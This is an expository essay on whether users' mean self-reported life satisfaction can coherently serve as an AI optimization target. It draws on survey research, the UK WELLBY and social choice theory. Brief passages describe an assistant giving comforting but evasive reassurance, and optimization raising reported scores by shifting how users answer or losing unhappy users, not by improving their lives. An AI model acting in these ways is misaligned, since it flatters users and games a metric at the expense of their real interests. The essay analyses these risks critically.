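# Self-reported wellbeing as an aggregate target for AI optimization

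## What it means to make reported wellbeing an AI system's target

Self-reported wellbeing is people's own rating of how satisfied they are with their lives or how they feel, usually given as a number on a fixed scale. Psychologists and economists study these ratings, and the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has included wellbeing questions in a large population survey since 2011. An AI company could use its users' mean rating as an aggregate target, tuning its system to raise that number. Whether this makes sense depends on what the ratings measure, whether they can be meaningfully combined across people, and what happens to them once the company tunes a system to raise them.

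Suppose the developer of an AI assistant with several million users randomly gives each user one of two versions, A or B. Three months later, it asks a sample from each group, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 for "not at all" to 10 for "completely". This question comes from the UK's Office for National Statistics, and HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) gives British civil servants the same wording. Users of A average 7.10 and users of B average 7.15, so the developer keeps B, builds a new version to test against it, and repeats the comparison. The developer doesn't ask users whether the assistant improved their lives, but infers this from the gap between the two groups, which, apart from chance, differ only in the version they had.

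Detecting gaps of this size requires large samples. If answers have a standard deviation of two points, a true difference of 0.05 takes roughly 25,000 answers per version to detect, at 5% significance and 80% power. Drawing on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) concluded in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that ranking changes seldom move satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to pick up. The developer's procedure is therefore feasible but slow and expensive.

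So far the developer only selects among finished versions, but wellbeing reports could also be used in training, as ratings of replies already are. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's candidate outputs, and training makes outputs like the favoured ones more likely. Since people cannot rate everything, developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score people would give a new output, and use that prediction to guide training. To target life satisfaction this way, the developer would need a reward model that predicts from a conversation how the user will answer a survey weeks later.

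### Three kinds of report

The word "satisfaction" covers several kinds of answer, and much confusion comes from swapping one for another.

When users rate one reply with a thumbs-up, a number of stars, or a choice between two drafts, they are judging a product. The equivalent on a video platform is the question that appears under a clip. Cunningham and colleagues call such questions item-level surveys and distinguish them from user-level surveys, which concern a person's overall experience or attitudes.

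Momentary feeling is how happy, anxious or bored a person is now, or was over a short recent period. Two of the four official British questions come close to this, since they are about how happy and how anxious the respondent felt "yesterday".

Life satisfaction is a person's rating of their life as a whole, and the developer's survey question is the standard example. (The remaining official question, on whether the things one does are worthwhile, fits none of these headings well.)

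These reports can move in different directions. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking an assistant for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. The comforting reply, that the other person is probably just busy, does well in any single-turn comparison and may lift the user's mood. But repeated over weeks, it can delay the user in looking honestly at the situation.

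Even careful engineers mix up different kinds of reported wellbeing. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, trained a recommender at the Chinese video company Kuaishou on the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" They justify the question with a theory about people's direct experience, which concerns momentary feeling, but they treat the answers as a reflection of "true" satisfaction. To validate the question, they compared answers with behaviour and found that users who chose "Satisfied" also engaged more than usual with the video. But they had introduced the questionnaire because clicks and watch time are noisy, biased proxies. Agreement with those proxies is evidence that people do not answer at random, but it is little evidence that the answers track how well anyone's life is going.

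### Present uses and proposals

Reports about single items already guide recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos a person sees next. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) reconstructs two early cases from public documents. YouTube had optimized for watch time, on the theory that people who watch longer are happier. From about 2015 it also surveyed users on whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations, and built the results into the objectives of its ranking system. Facebook began in 2017 from research on social media and wellbeing, but gave its product teams the narrower goal of "meaningful social interactions", which it measured by asking a panel of thousands of people what had been meaningful to them. It used a model to predict which posts would lead to such interactions and showed those posts higher in the feed. The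 company told investors that related changes to video had cut time spent on the site by roughly 5%.

By 2024, five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were using item-level surveys, but such surveys yield few answers. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those prompts get a click, so fewer than one view in ten thousand produces an answer. Several platforms fill the gap with models that predict how other users would have answered. One platform reported a correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. A system that ranks by such predictions is mostly optimizing a rough estimate of what people would report.

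Life satisfaction has had its main practical use in government. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, defines the wellbeing year, or WELLBY, as a one-point change in life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale for one person for one year. Analysts then multiply the number of WELLBYs by a standard sum, which was £13,000 in the original guidance, according to the OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom*. CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics, gives the current figure as £15,920 in 2024 prices. Under this method, a move from 2 to 3 is worth as much as a move from 8 to 9, whoever makes it. What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) states the premise that each person counts equally, and so does each point on the scale. The developer who compares 7.10 with 7.15 relies on the same premise. British officials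 do not decide by the sum alone, however, because *The Green Book* requires them to weigh it against risks, effects on different groups and benefits that have no price.

In 2020, Stray proposed that companies choose a community wellbeing measure together with the people it concerns, use it both to judge managers and as an objective for the algorithm, and revise it as results come in. He argued that community wellbeing is more than the total of individual wellbeing, and that an average over everyone can hide harm to one city or subgroup, so he did not intend the measure to be a plain average of individual answers.

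Anderson and colleagues want providers of large language models to offer at least one opt-in mode optimized for long-term wellbeing instead of approval of the next reply. Users who agreed to it would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Providers would use the answers for evaluation first, and for training only where they had been validated. For study-level evaluation, Anderson and colleagues suggest existing instruments such as the Satisfaction With Life Scale. For training, they include models that predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its early part, which is the reward model described above with a longer horizon. They also call for several separate objectives, with explicit limits on failures such as manipulation. Maximizing one mean is cruder than any of these proposals, but any scheme that at some point averages people's answers to decide between two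 versions shares whatever problems that step has.

### The case for asking people

The argument for such targets begins with people's authority over their own lives. A woman is better placed than her doctor or an AI company to say whether she finds her life satisfying. A target built from outside indicators, such as income or hours of sleep, replaces her idea of a good life with someone else's.

People are less reliable when they predict their own wellbeing. HM Treasury's guidance cites survey research in which the things people expected to make them happy often did not, and it warns that the jobs people take and the neighbourhoods they move to may not reveal what they later experience. This supports the developer's decision to ask users only how satisfied they are now and to use random assignment to identify causes. The life satisfaction question also has good evidence behind it. Stray cites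 work in which answers to it correlate with how people make major life decisions and are informative enough to compare policies quantitatively.

Most large platforms instead rank content mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, shares and viewing time. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about every tweet. The algorithm's selection expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and it left readers feeling worse about that side. Readers did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked.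 In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adult social media users, feeds built from what participants said they wanted differed more from the engagement-maximizing feed than a random feed did.

Both studies are good evidence against treating behaviour as a stand-in for judgement. They are weaker evidence for a life satisfaction target, because participants judged posts and feeds, not their lives. But the objection to clicks also applies, less strongly, to ratings. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, object that RLHF takes what users prefer in the moment as a proxy for what benefits them over time, so slow effects such as lost skills or dependence never reach the training signal. A developer who accepts both objections will look for a report about the person's life, made some time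 after the conversation, and life satisfaction is the obvious candidate.

Collecting later reports of this general kind is feasible. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) summarizes joint work with the MIT Media Lab, which ran a randomized trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and reported their loneliness, their contact with other people and their dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI cautions that self-reports may not capture what users truly feel, and that emotionally intense use is limited to such a small group that its effects may not show up in a platform-wide average.

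### Three tests of a coherent objective

The mean may still not be a coherent objective. It is one only if the developer can use it to decide which version to keep, and if that decision reflects users' wellbeing rather than how they happen to fill in the scale. Three questions distinguish the ways it could fail these conditions.

*Does the objective rank the options consistently?* If B beats A and C beats B, then C should beat A. Some methods of combining people's views fail this test. Suppose three users rank three versions in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. One majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so a developer who followed the majority could keep switching versions forever. Averages avoid this problem because they are numbers, which have a fixed order. Sampling error can distort the developer's estimates of the averages, but the true averages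 always form a ranking. This is true whatever is being averaged, so people who doubt reported wellbeing as a target can accept that it ranks options consistently. The dispute is over the other two questions.

*Does the ranking stay the same under every recoding that the data cannot rule out?* Each person turns some state *s* into a reported number *r* by a rule *f*, called the reporting function, so that *r* = *f*(*s*). The developer sees only *r*. It knows that a person who moves from 6 to 7 is claiming to be more satisfied, but not whether the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Only the order of the numbers is meaningful on an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, while equal steps also mean equal differences on an interval scale, such as degrees on a thermometer. Means depend on the size of the steps, so they require an interval scale.

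An example with two users shows how the coding of answers can change which version scores higher. Both users would answer 6 under version A, while under version B one would answer 4 and the other 9, so B has the higher mean, 6.5 against 6. Now suppose that each step above 6 marks only half as large an improvement as each step below it, so that an answer of 9 stands for 7.5. The order of the answers is unchanged, but B's mean falls to 5.75, below A's. The answers alone don't show which coding is right, but other evidence might, so the test is limited to recodings that the available data don't rule out.

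Users may also differ in how they translate their wellbeing into a score. Random assignment partly protects against this, since it spreads people who habitually give high scores about equally across both groups. But it does not ensure that a point represents the same amount of wellbeing for every user, which any sum of wellbeing across people requires.

Reported wellbeing may stop tracking actual wellbeing once an AI system optimizes for it. In the formula *r* = *f*(*s*), the report can rise because the user's state improves, or because *f* changes and the user now calls an 8 what used to be a 7. The mean can also rise because dissatisfied users stop answering. A developer that keeps whichever version scores higher will keep the gain in all three cases. Stray connects this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure changes its meaning once it becomes a target, because people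 adapt their behaviour to it. Equal intervals on the scale don't prevent this, just as a perfect thermometer still gives the wrong room temperature if someone holds a match to it.

Selecting among versions of a system can by itself optimize strongly for a metric. Stray quotes a YouTube vice president as saying that the company's engineers found around 150 changes in 2016 that each raised watch time, some by as little as 0.2%. A civil servant who values a new park in WELLBYs takes a relation between parks and life satisfaction already observed in other people's lives and applies it once. The developer, by contrast, would be searching repeatedly for whatever raises reported wellbeing.

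## What people have in mind when they answer a wellbeing question

Two users who both answer 7 may be rating different things. One may take "nowadays" to mean this week and think about her own health and job, while the other may look back over several years and count his daughter's illness as part of his life. The developer who compares versions A and B treats both 7s as answers to the same question. The developer needs to know whether users are rating the same thing before asking whether they use the scale in the same way.

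### Asking respondents what they were thinking of

Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, asked people directly what they had in mind when they answered a wellbeing question. In June 2014, 3,040 American adults completed their online survey. The sample roughly matched the population on sex and marital status but was better educated and more often white. Each person answered one of eight wellbeing questions, picked at random, so each question had between 359 and 397 respondents. Three were close to standard survey questions: satisfaction with life as a whole "these days", overall happiness, and the ladder, on which people place themselves between the worst possible life for them (0) and the best (10). The other five were new, including a question about "your overall personal well-being" and a nearly identical one about "you and your family".

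Respondents then moved sliders, with their answer still on the screen, to show how much weight they had given to fifteen aspects of life, nine periods of time and seven groups of people. The researchers coded each slider from 0 to 100.

On average, people gave each aspect of life a similar weight whichever of the eight questions they answered. Average weights ran from about 35 to about 75, with income and financial security, family life, physical health, mental health and security about the future at the top. The average weights for any two questions correlated at between 0.89 and 0.99. The differences were small and unsurprising. People answering the ladder or life satisfaction question gave income more weight than mental health, while those answering the happiness question weighted the two equally.

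Respondents disagreed more about which period of time to consider. On average, they gave every period, from "right this moment" to their entire life, a weight between roughly 50 and 70. On all three standard questions, the present moment and today received more weight than life as a whole, which is odd because researchers often treat the answers as considered judgments of a person's life. Individual answers also varied widely. One ladder respondent gave the present moment and today 100 and everything else 0, while another gave 100 to her entire life, including what she expected of the future, and 0 to the rest.

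Most respondents also said they had considered other people. On the happiness question, 75% gave at least some weight to a group larger than themselves. That share is probably too high, because the slider started at its midpoint and anyone who left it there counted as including others. Respondents who reported thinking of others then rated each group separately, and they rated themselves highest and their immediate family second.

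| Question | Median answer (0–10) | Time | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 6 | Present outweighs whole life | Slightly less weight on everyone but oneself than in the next two questions |
| Life satisfaction | 8 | Present outweighs whole life | Nearly the same as happiness |
| Happiness | 8 | Present outweighs whole life, perhaps a little more strongly | 75% give some weight to a larger group; average weight just under 30 |
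| Personal wellbeing | 8 | Strongest focus on the present | Oneself 80, immediate family 60 |
| Family wellbeing | 8 | Present outweighs whole life | Oneself 73, immediate family 72; 90% give some weight to a larger group |

Respondents' accounts of what they had in mind may be unreliable, since the median respondent took 12.6 seconds to answer the wellbeing question and some may have invented their reasons afterwards. But the weights on twelve of the aspects correlated at 0.77 with weights that an earlier survey had derived from hypothetical choices. The differences between questions are the most solid result, because respondents were randomly assigned to questions. The absolute levels are weaker evidence, because an average of 60 for "today" could mean that everyone gave it moderate weight, or that six people in ten thought only of today and the other four ignored it.

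Groups also interpreted the questions differently. Compared with men and employed people, women and unemployed people focused more on the present, and more on themselves and their families relative to other people. When Benjamin and colleagues adjusted for whom respondents had in mind, the estimated wellbeing gap associated with unemployment grew by 7% and the gap associated with being non-white by 57%, while the gap in favour of women shrank by 10%. Adjusting for time horizon changed nothing, possibly because the sliders measured it too roughly.

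Random assignment spreads these different interpretations of the question about equally across versions A and B, but it doesn't establish what the difference between the two averages measures.

### When two people order the same lives differently

When people give different weights to aspects of life, it can be impossible for the developer to convert one person's answers into another's the way one converts Fahrenheit into Celsius. All this would matter less if such a conversion were possible.

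Take two users, Ana and Ben, and describe any life by two scores from 0 to 10, one for health (*h*) and one for money (*m*). Ana's overall judgement is 0.8*h* + 0.2*m*, and Ben's is 0.2*h* + 0.8*m*. Each reports that judgement exactly, so neither has any quirk in the use of numbers. Here is how they would rate three lives:

| Life | Health | Money | Ana's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
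| P | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Q | 4 | 5 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| R | 4 | 8 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

Ana ranks P above R, and Ben ranks R above P. No formula, linear or not, can convert Ben's numbers into Ana's. Ben gives both P and Q a 4.8, but Ana gives P a 7.2 and Q a 4.2, so the formula would have to turn 4.8 into two different numbers. Methods that correct only for how high a person's reports tend to be and how strongly those reports respond to changes therefore rely on the assumption that everyone ranks lives in the same order.

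The developer could instead rate every life as the average respondent would. If Ana and Ben are the whole population, that means equal weights, and P and R both score 6. But if Ana moves from P to R, her own rating falls by 2.4 points while her score on the common scale stays the same. The developer asked Ana because she is the best judge of her own life, and using the common scale overrides her judgment.

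What the mean measures also depends on where Ana's weights come from, which her rating doesn't show. If she cares more about health than Ben does, the mean at least combines things people care about, although nobody has shown that her points and his are worth the same. If she cares about money as much as he does but had been asking the assistant about her back pain when the survey arrived, the mean partly reflects what was on her mind.

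Adding up wellbeing answers can count the same wellbeing more than once, depending on whose lives and what period respondents have in mind. If a mother includes her son's happiness in her rating and he also answers the survey, the total counts his happiness twice. A similar problem affects the WELLBY, which adds up life satisfaction points year by year. This works if each answer covers only the current year, but a person who rates her whole life includes the same decades in every annual answer, so the sum counts them repeatedly.

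Economists estimate the money value of having a job by comparing how unemployment and income relate to reported wellbeing. Benjamin and colleagues show that the meaning of this estimate depends on what period people have in mind when they answer. If they are reporting on the present, the estimate is a one-off cost. If they are reporting on their whole lifetime, then under some simplifying assumptions the same figure is a cost for every year, and the total is many times larger. Some researchers have treated answers to one American happiness question as a measure of current wellbeing, while others have treated answers to the same question as a measure of expected future wellbeing.

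### Asking about narrower aspects and weighting them

The main proposed solution, which several of the same economists put forward in 2014, is to ask about narrower aspects of wellbeing, such as health, family relationships and financial security, instead of relying on one broad question. Researchers combine the answers using weights taken from people's stated preferences (their choices between hypothetical options). A person's index is *M*₁*a*₁ + *M*₂*a*₂ + …, where each *a* is her reported level of one aspect and each *M* is what one more point of that aspect is worth to her.

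The largest application so far is *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). Respondents first rated aspects of their lives over the past year from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes from those levels. If a woman would rather have her family's happiness rise by 4 points than her physical health rise by 5, a point of family happiness is worth more than 1.25 times as much to her as a point of health. Many such choices, with changes of different sizes, narrow down the ratio. The main analysis used 574,282 choices by 896 people over 126 aspects.

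For parents, a point of "your children's health" was worth about 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect. The other leading aspects, which concerned family, money and health, were typically worth 5 to 20 times the average. A point of "how satisfied you are with your life" was worth only about twice the average.

If life satisfaction summed up everything people care about, a one-point gain in it should be worth more to them than a one-point gain in any single ingredient, so this result counts against using it as the sole target. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the survey asked respondents to imagine that everything else stayed the same. A rise in satisfaction with no change in family, money or health may be little more than a pleasant feeling, and respondents may have valued it as such.

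The index would be hard to produce. The first questionnaire alone took a median of 36 minutes, and of the 5,970 people who completed it, only 896 passed the quality checks and answered enough follow-up questions to enter the main analysis. Few users of an AI assistant would answer a questionnaire that long. The list of aspects also needs care, because a missing aspect gets no weight and overlapping ones, such as financial security and being able to support one's family, can count the same thing twice. The weights hold only for small changes around people's present lives, so researchers would have to re-estimate them as lives change. People can also choose what makes them look good when the choice is hypothetical. Respondents' judgements of which aspects a person might be embarrassed to want accounted for about 15% of the variation in the weights, although correcting for this left the ranking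 largely unchanged.

Deciding whose weights to use is harder. Among the 896 people in the main analysis, average weights were very similar across demographic groups, such as men and women or rich and poor, but individuals within each group differed a good deal. Respondents agreed unusually well on the value of the standard wellbeing measures, but even on these, a person one standard deviation above the average valued a point about 1.8 to 2.6 times as highly as the typical respondent. Separate weights for women or pensioners would therefore capture little of the variation between people.

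Some of this variation reflects differences in people's circumstances rather than the kind of disagreement Ana and Ben have. A poor, healthy woman may value an extra point of financial security more than a rich, ill man does, even if the two would rank all possible lives identically. Benjamin and colleagues found that, for many aspects, people who had less of something tended to place a higher value on an increase in it. For other aspects, they found no relation or the opposite one, which suggests real differences in taste.

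With personal weights, Ana's index and Ben's will still sometimes rank the same lives in opposite orders. Their choices also reveal only the ratios between their weights. Multiplying all of Ana's weights by ten would change none of her decisions, so we can't use those decisions to determine how large her index should be relative to Ben's. With pooled weights, everyone's index ranks lives in the same way, but the average overrides some people's priorities. The method's main advantage is that it makes the weights explicit, whereas people answering a single broad question apply their own weights without reporting them.

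Some evidence suggests that personal weights make little practical difference. In *Individual Importance Weighting of Domain Satisfaction Ratings does Not Increase Validity*, respondents rated the importance of ten areas of life and their satisfaction with each on five-point scales, and completed the Satisfaction With Life Scale. Weighting each area by its importance to the respondent did not make the combined score more valid. But five-point importance ratings are much cruder than trade-offs, and almost any weights give similar totals when satisfaction with different areas rises and falls together. If an assistant helped people earn more but left them less time for friends, satisfaction would rise in one area and fall in the other, and whether the assistant had done good would depend on the weights.

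### A different question is a different objective

The wording of the survey is part of the developer's target. In the 2014 survey, replacing "personal" wellbeing with that of "you and your family" made the weight on immediate family equal to the weight on oneself. Randomly formed groups gave a median answer of 6 to the ladder question and 8 to the life satisfaction question, whereas versions A and B differed by 0.05. The labels at the ends of the scales may explain some of the two-point difference, but a developer who switched questions between two tests still could not compare the results.

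Established surveys don't offer a neutral timeframe either. *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) lists wordings from major surveys, including "these days", "nowadays", "yesterday" and "the past week". If the developer asks the user who keeps seeking reassurance about a romantic interest how she feels right now, just after a comforting reply, the comforting version of the assistant will probably win. If the developer asks her about the past year, three months into the test, nine of the twelve months she is rating came before she had that version. "Nowadays" avoids both extremes but leaves the period up to her, so two users with the same history can answer about different stretches of it.

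Benjamin and colleagues recommend adapting the wording to the purpose and, where possible, adding follow-up questions about what respondents had in mind. A developer could easily do both, for example by asking about "your own life over the past four weeks" and showing a small subsample the sliders for time and people. That would make the answers more alike in what they cover, but it would also narrow the target, because selecting an assistant on four-week reports ignores benefits and harms that take a year to appear.

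## What adding up wellbeing across people presupposes

Even if every user answered about the same four weeks and had the same aspects of life in mind, averaging their scores would still mean adding one user's points to another's, which makes sense only if their points are worth the same. Social choice theorists, who study how to turn many people's preferences or wellbeing into one ranking for the group, have worked out what each way of combining people's numbers assumes.

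### Recoding the numbers without losing information

A forecast of 20 degrees Celsius and one of 68 degrees Fahrenheit describe the same weather, so a decision based on the forecast should not depend on which scale it uses. Economists apply the same requirement to wellbeing and call it information invariance. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) sets out the test. It first specifies which recodings of people's numbers preserve all the information in them. Applying any one of those recodings to every option must then leave the ranking of the options unchanged. If the ranking changes, it depended on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

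Take two people, Cora and Dan. Option X gives Cora 7 and Dan 4, and option Y gives them 5 each.

| Numbers used | X (Cora, Dan) | Y (Cora, Dan) | Totals, X and Y | Lowest number, X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7, 4 | 5, 5 | 11 and 10 | 4 and 5 |
| Dan's numbers times 3 | 7, 12 | 5, 15 | 19 and 20 | 7 and 5 |
| Dan's numbers plus 10 | 7, 14 | 5, 15 | 21 and 20 | 7 and 5 |
| Every 4 becomes a 1 | 7, 1 | 5, 5 | 8 and 10 | 1 and 5 |

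On the original numbers, X has the higher total, 11 to 10. If Dan's numbers are tripled, Y has the higher total, 20 to 19. The tripled numbers are right if each of Dan's points represents three times as much wellbeing as each of Cora's, and a developer with no evidence about whether it does has no grounds for choosing X. Adding 10 to Dan's numbers doesn't change the ranking, because both totals rise by 10. Comparing totals therefore requires a point to represent the same amount of wellbeing for Cora and Dan, but their scales can have different zero points.

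The economist John Harsanyi draws the same distinction. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, adds that maximizing the sum and maximizing the mean come to the same thing as long as the number of people is fixed. (For an AI company it may not be. A version that drives away dissatisfied users can raise the mean and lower the total.)

The problem of units remains even with a large sample and random assignment. If half the users of each version are like Cora and half are like Dan, the developer will see means of 5.5 for X and 5.0 for Y however many people answer. If each of Dan's points is worth three of Cora's, the correct means in her units are 9.5 for X and 10 for Y.

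### From no comparison to full comparison

In the least informative case, each person's numbers show only how she ranks the options, and wellbeing can't be compared between people. Any recoding that keeps a person's own order is then harmless, even if each person's numbers are recoded differently. Tripling Dan's numbers is such a recoding, so the sum fails the test. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person has the highest number, also fails. Before the tripling it chooses Y, whose lowest number is 5 against 4 for X, and afterwards it chooses X, whose lowest number is 7 against 5 for Y. The developer can use only each user's ranking, which is the information voters give on a ranked ballot.

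In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options and a finite group of at least two people, no method of combining people's preference rankings can meet four mild-looking conditions. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen 1999), a Nobel lecture, goes through them. The method has to produce a complete and consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are. If everyone prefers X to Y, X has to rank higher. The ranking of X against Y may depend only on people's preferences between those two options, a condition known as independence. And no single person may dictate the result.

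Majority voting breaks the first condition, as the three users with the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B showed. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it, always produces a consistent ranking but breaks independence. If three of five users prefer A to B, A wins. If a version C is then added, and those three rank it last while the other two rank it between B and A, B beats A by 7 points to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

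This matters for AI because developers often train on comparisons between two replies, which don't show how one rater's gain compares with another's. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard method of fitting a reward model to such comparisons ranks replies by their Borda scores, at least in an idealized case with unlimited data and a separate score for every reply. Adding near-copies of one reply to the training set can then change the scores of the others.

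Sen proved that Arrow's conclusion still holds when each person's numbers form an interval scale, with even steps, but can't be compared with other people's. Under independence, the developer can use only two numbers per person when ranking X against Y, and multiplying and adding can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, multiplying Cora's 7 and 5 by 49.5 and subtracting 246.5 gives 100 and 1. The developer needs evidence that every user's scale has even steps, but that evidence can't justify a mean until something connects one user's steps to another's.

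Unit comparability provides that connection. Under this assumption, the developer can multiply everyone's numbers by the same positive amount and add a different constant for each person, but it cannot triple Dan's numbers alone. The allowed changes never alter how the sum ranks the options, but they can alter maximin's ranking. For example, adding 10 to Dan's numbers changes who is worst off and makes X the winner.

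Maximin requires comparing people's levels, such as whether Dan at 4 is worse off than Cora at 5, but not measuring how much worse off he is. The numbers can therefore be recoded in any way that keeps the order of all of them and treats everyone alike, such as turning every 4 into a 1. That recoding reverses the totals, but the worst-off person is still better off in Y. Comparing levels in this purely ordinal way is enough to escape Arrow's result, but it still leaves a narrow choice of rules. Blackorby and Bossert report that if the ranking must also treat people alike, respond when everyone gains and not jump after tiny changes, the only rules left depend on a single position in the distribution, such as the worst-off person, the best-off or the one in the middle.

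With full comparability, both levels and gains have the same meaning for everyone, so the numbers can be rescaled only by multiplying them all by the same factor and adding the same constant to each. This rescaling doesn't change how the sum or maximin ranks outcomes, but it can change the rankings given by some other attractive rules. A developer who wanted to give extra weight to people with low scores might add up the square roots of everyone's answers, which puts X ahead of Y, 4.65 to 4.47. Subtracting 4 from every number in the example puts Y ahead, 2 to 1.73. Blackorby and Bossert show that rules of this kind require ratios between wellbeing numbers to be meaningful, which requires a zero point that isn't arbitrary.

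### The result behind the sum

The best-known formal argument for the sum comes from d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977). *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* shows that if a planner can compare gains between people but not levels, the sum is the only rule that satisfies independence, the strong Pareto principle and anonymity. Under the strong Pareto principle, a change that benefits someone and harms nobody is an improvement. Anonymity means that it makes no difference which person has which numbers. The result also requires a finite group, at least three options, and a rule that works for every possible set of numbers in which each person's numbers stay within some finite range.

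The proof is short enough to follow on Cora and Dan. Compare Y with a slightly worse version of X that gives Cora 7 and Dan 3, so that both options total 10. Independence and the Pareto principle together ensure that only the two lists of numbers matter, and anonymity lets us write each list with the lower number first:

- The lists are now (3, 7) and (5, 5).
- Unit comparability lets us subtract a separate constant in each position. Subtracting 3 in the first and 5 in the second gives (0, 2) and (2, 0).
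- These are the same numbers in a different order, so by anonymity the two options are equally good.

The real X gives Dan 4 instead of 3 and leaves Cora's level unchanged. By the Pareto principle, X is better than the version that tied with Y, so it is also better than Y. D'Aspremont and Gevers apply the same steps to groups of any size and reach the same conclusion, that equal totals are equally good and a higher total is better.

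A developer who accepts the three conditions and can compare gains but not levels therefore has no alternative to the sum. The theorem assumes unit comparability, so it can't help the developer find out whether gains can be compared. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) describes this as a general gap in the literature, where economists had derived rules from comparability without establishing when comparisons are justified. The paper offers a theory of when a common unit exists.

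Using the sum also means ignoring who is badly off. D'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that this indifference to distribution is already part of the assumption that only gains are comparable, since a planner who cannot compare levels cannot identify the worst-off person. Sen objects that if someone with a disability gets less enjoyment from each pound than other people do, a government that maximizes total wellbeing will give her less money. An AI developer that maximizes total reported wellbeing would similarly focus on the users whose answers rise most easily. Some of them would be people it can help a great deal, but others would report a rise of many points when their lives improve only a little.

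### Can anyone know that the units match?

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) thought that no observation could show that two people's units of satisfaction match. He was criticizing colleagues who argued that moving income from rich to poor must raise total satisfaction because people value an extra pound less the more they have. He accepted that each person values an extra pound less as they get richer. But concluding that a pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one requires comparing two people's satisfaction.

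If two economists disagree about which of two goods A prefers, they can ask him or watch what he buys. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, Robbins wrote, "Asking them would provide no solution", because each might insist that he had more. A blood test wouldn't measure their satisfaction either. Robbins imagined a man who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. This amounts to multiplying one group's numbers by ten, and Robbins thought we could call the claim hateful but couldn't prove it wrong.

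Robbins regarded equal capacity for satisfaction as a useful convention that people could defend on practical or moral grounds, and he did not want governments to stop treating people as equals. In a later comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reprinted in 1997, he described the practical implications of the dispute as very slender. A developer could likewise count every user's points equally as a matter of policy, much as an election counts every vote equally. That is a respectable position, but the developer could then claim only that version B won under a fair rule, not that it had measured B doing more good.

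Harsanyi tried to derive the sum another way, from people's choices between gambles. If a woman is indifferent between getting an outcome for sure and a coin toss between her best and worst outcomes, her utility for that outcome is halfway between her utilities for the other two. *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) assumes that both individuals' and society's preferences between gambles follow the standard theory of rational choice under risk, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. It follows that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The last assumption makes social welfare depend only on people's utilities. A coin toss between two options puts each person's utility halfway between its values in the two, and must also put social welfare halfway between its values. Only a weighted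 sum, possibly plus a constant, has this property for every pair of options.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we triple Dan's utilities and cut his weight to a third, every social ranking stays the same, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone has fixed the units. Dan's choices between gambles can't fix the units, because he would make the same choices whether we wrote his utilities as 4 and 5 or as 12 and 15. Critics also deny that such utilities measure wellbeing. Arrow and John Rawls argued that the utilities express people's attitudes to gambling, and that these attitudes have no moral significance.

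Harsanyi knew that he needed something else to justify comparisons. Mongin (1994) lists the theorem as one of three arguments Harsanyi gave for utilitarianism. Another argues directly that comparisons between people have a factual basis. The later version of that argument starts from the claim that the same psychological laws apply to everyone. People get different amounts of satisfaction from the same circumstances because of their genes, upbringing and experience. If we knew those laws and enough about Dan, we could work out how satisfied he would be in any situation and compare him with Cora. We don't know the laws well, so we'll often be wrong, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but Harsanyi insists that a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful.

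This is a good answer to the claim that comparisons make no sense, but it is less helpful as a method. A psychological law that predicted only people's choices would have the same gap as the theorem, since tripling the satisfaction it assigned to everyone like Dan would leave its predictions unchanged. The law would have to explain something else too, such as how people feel or what they report.

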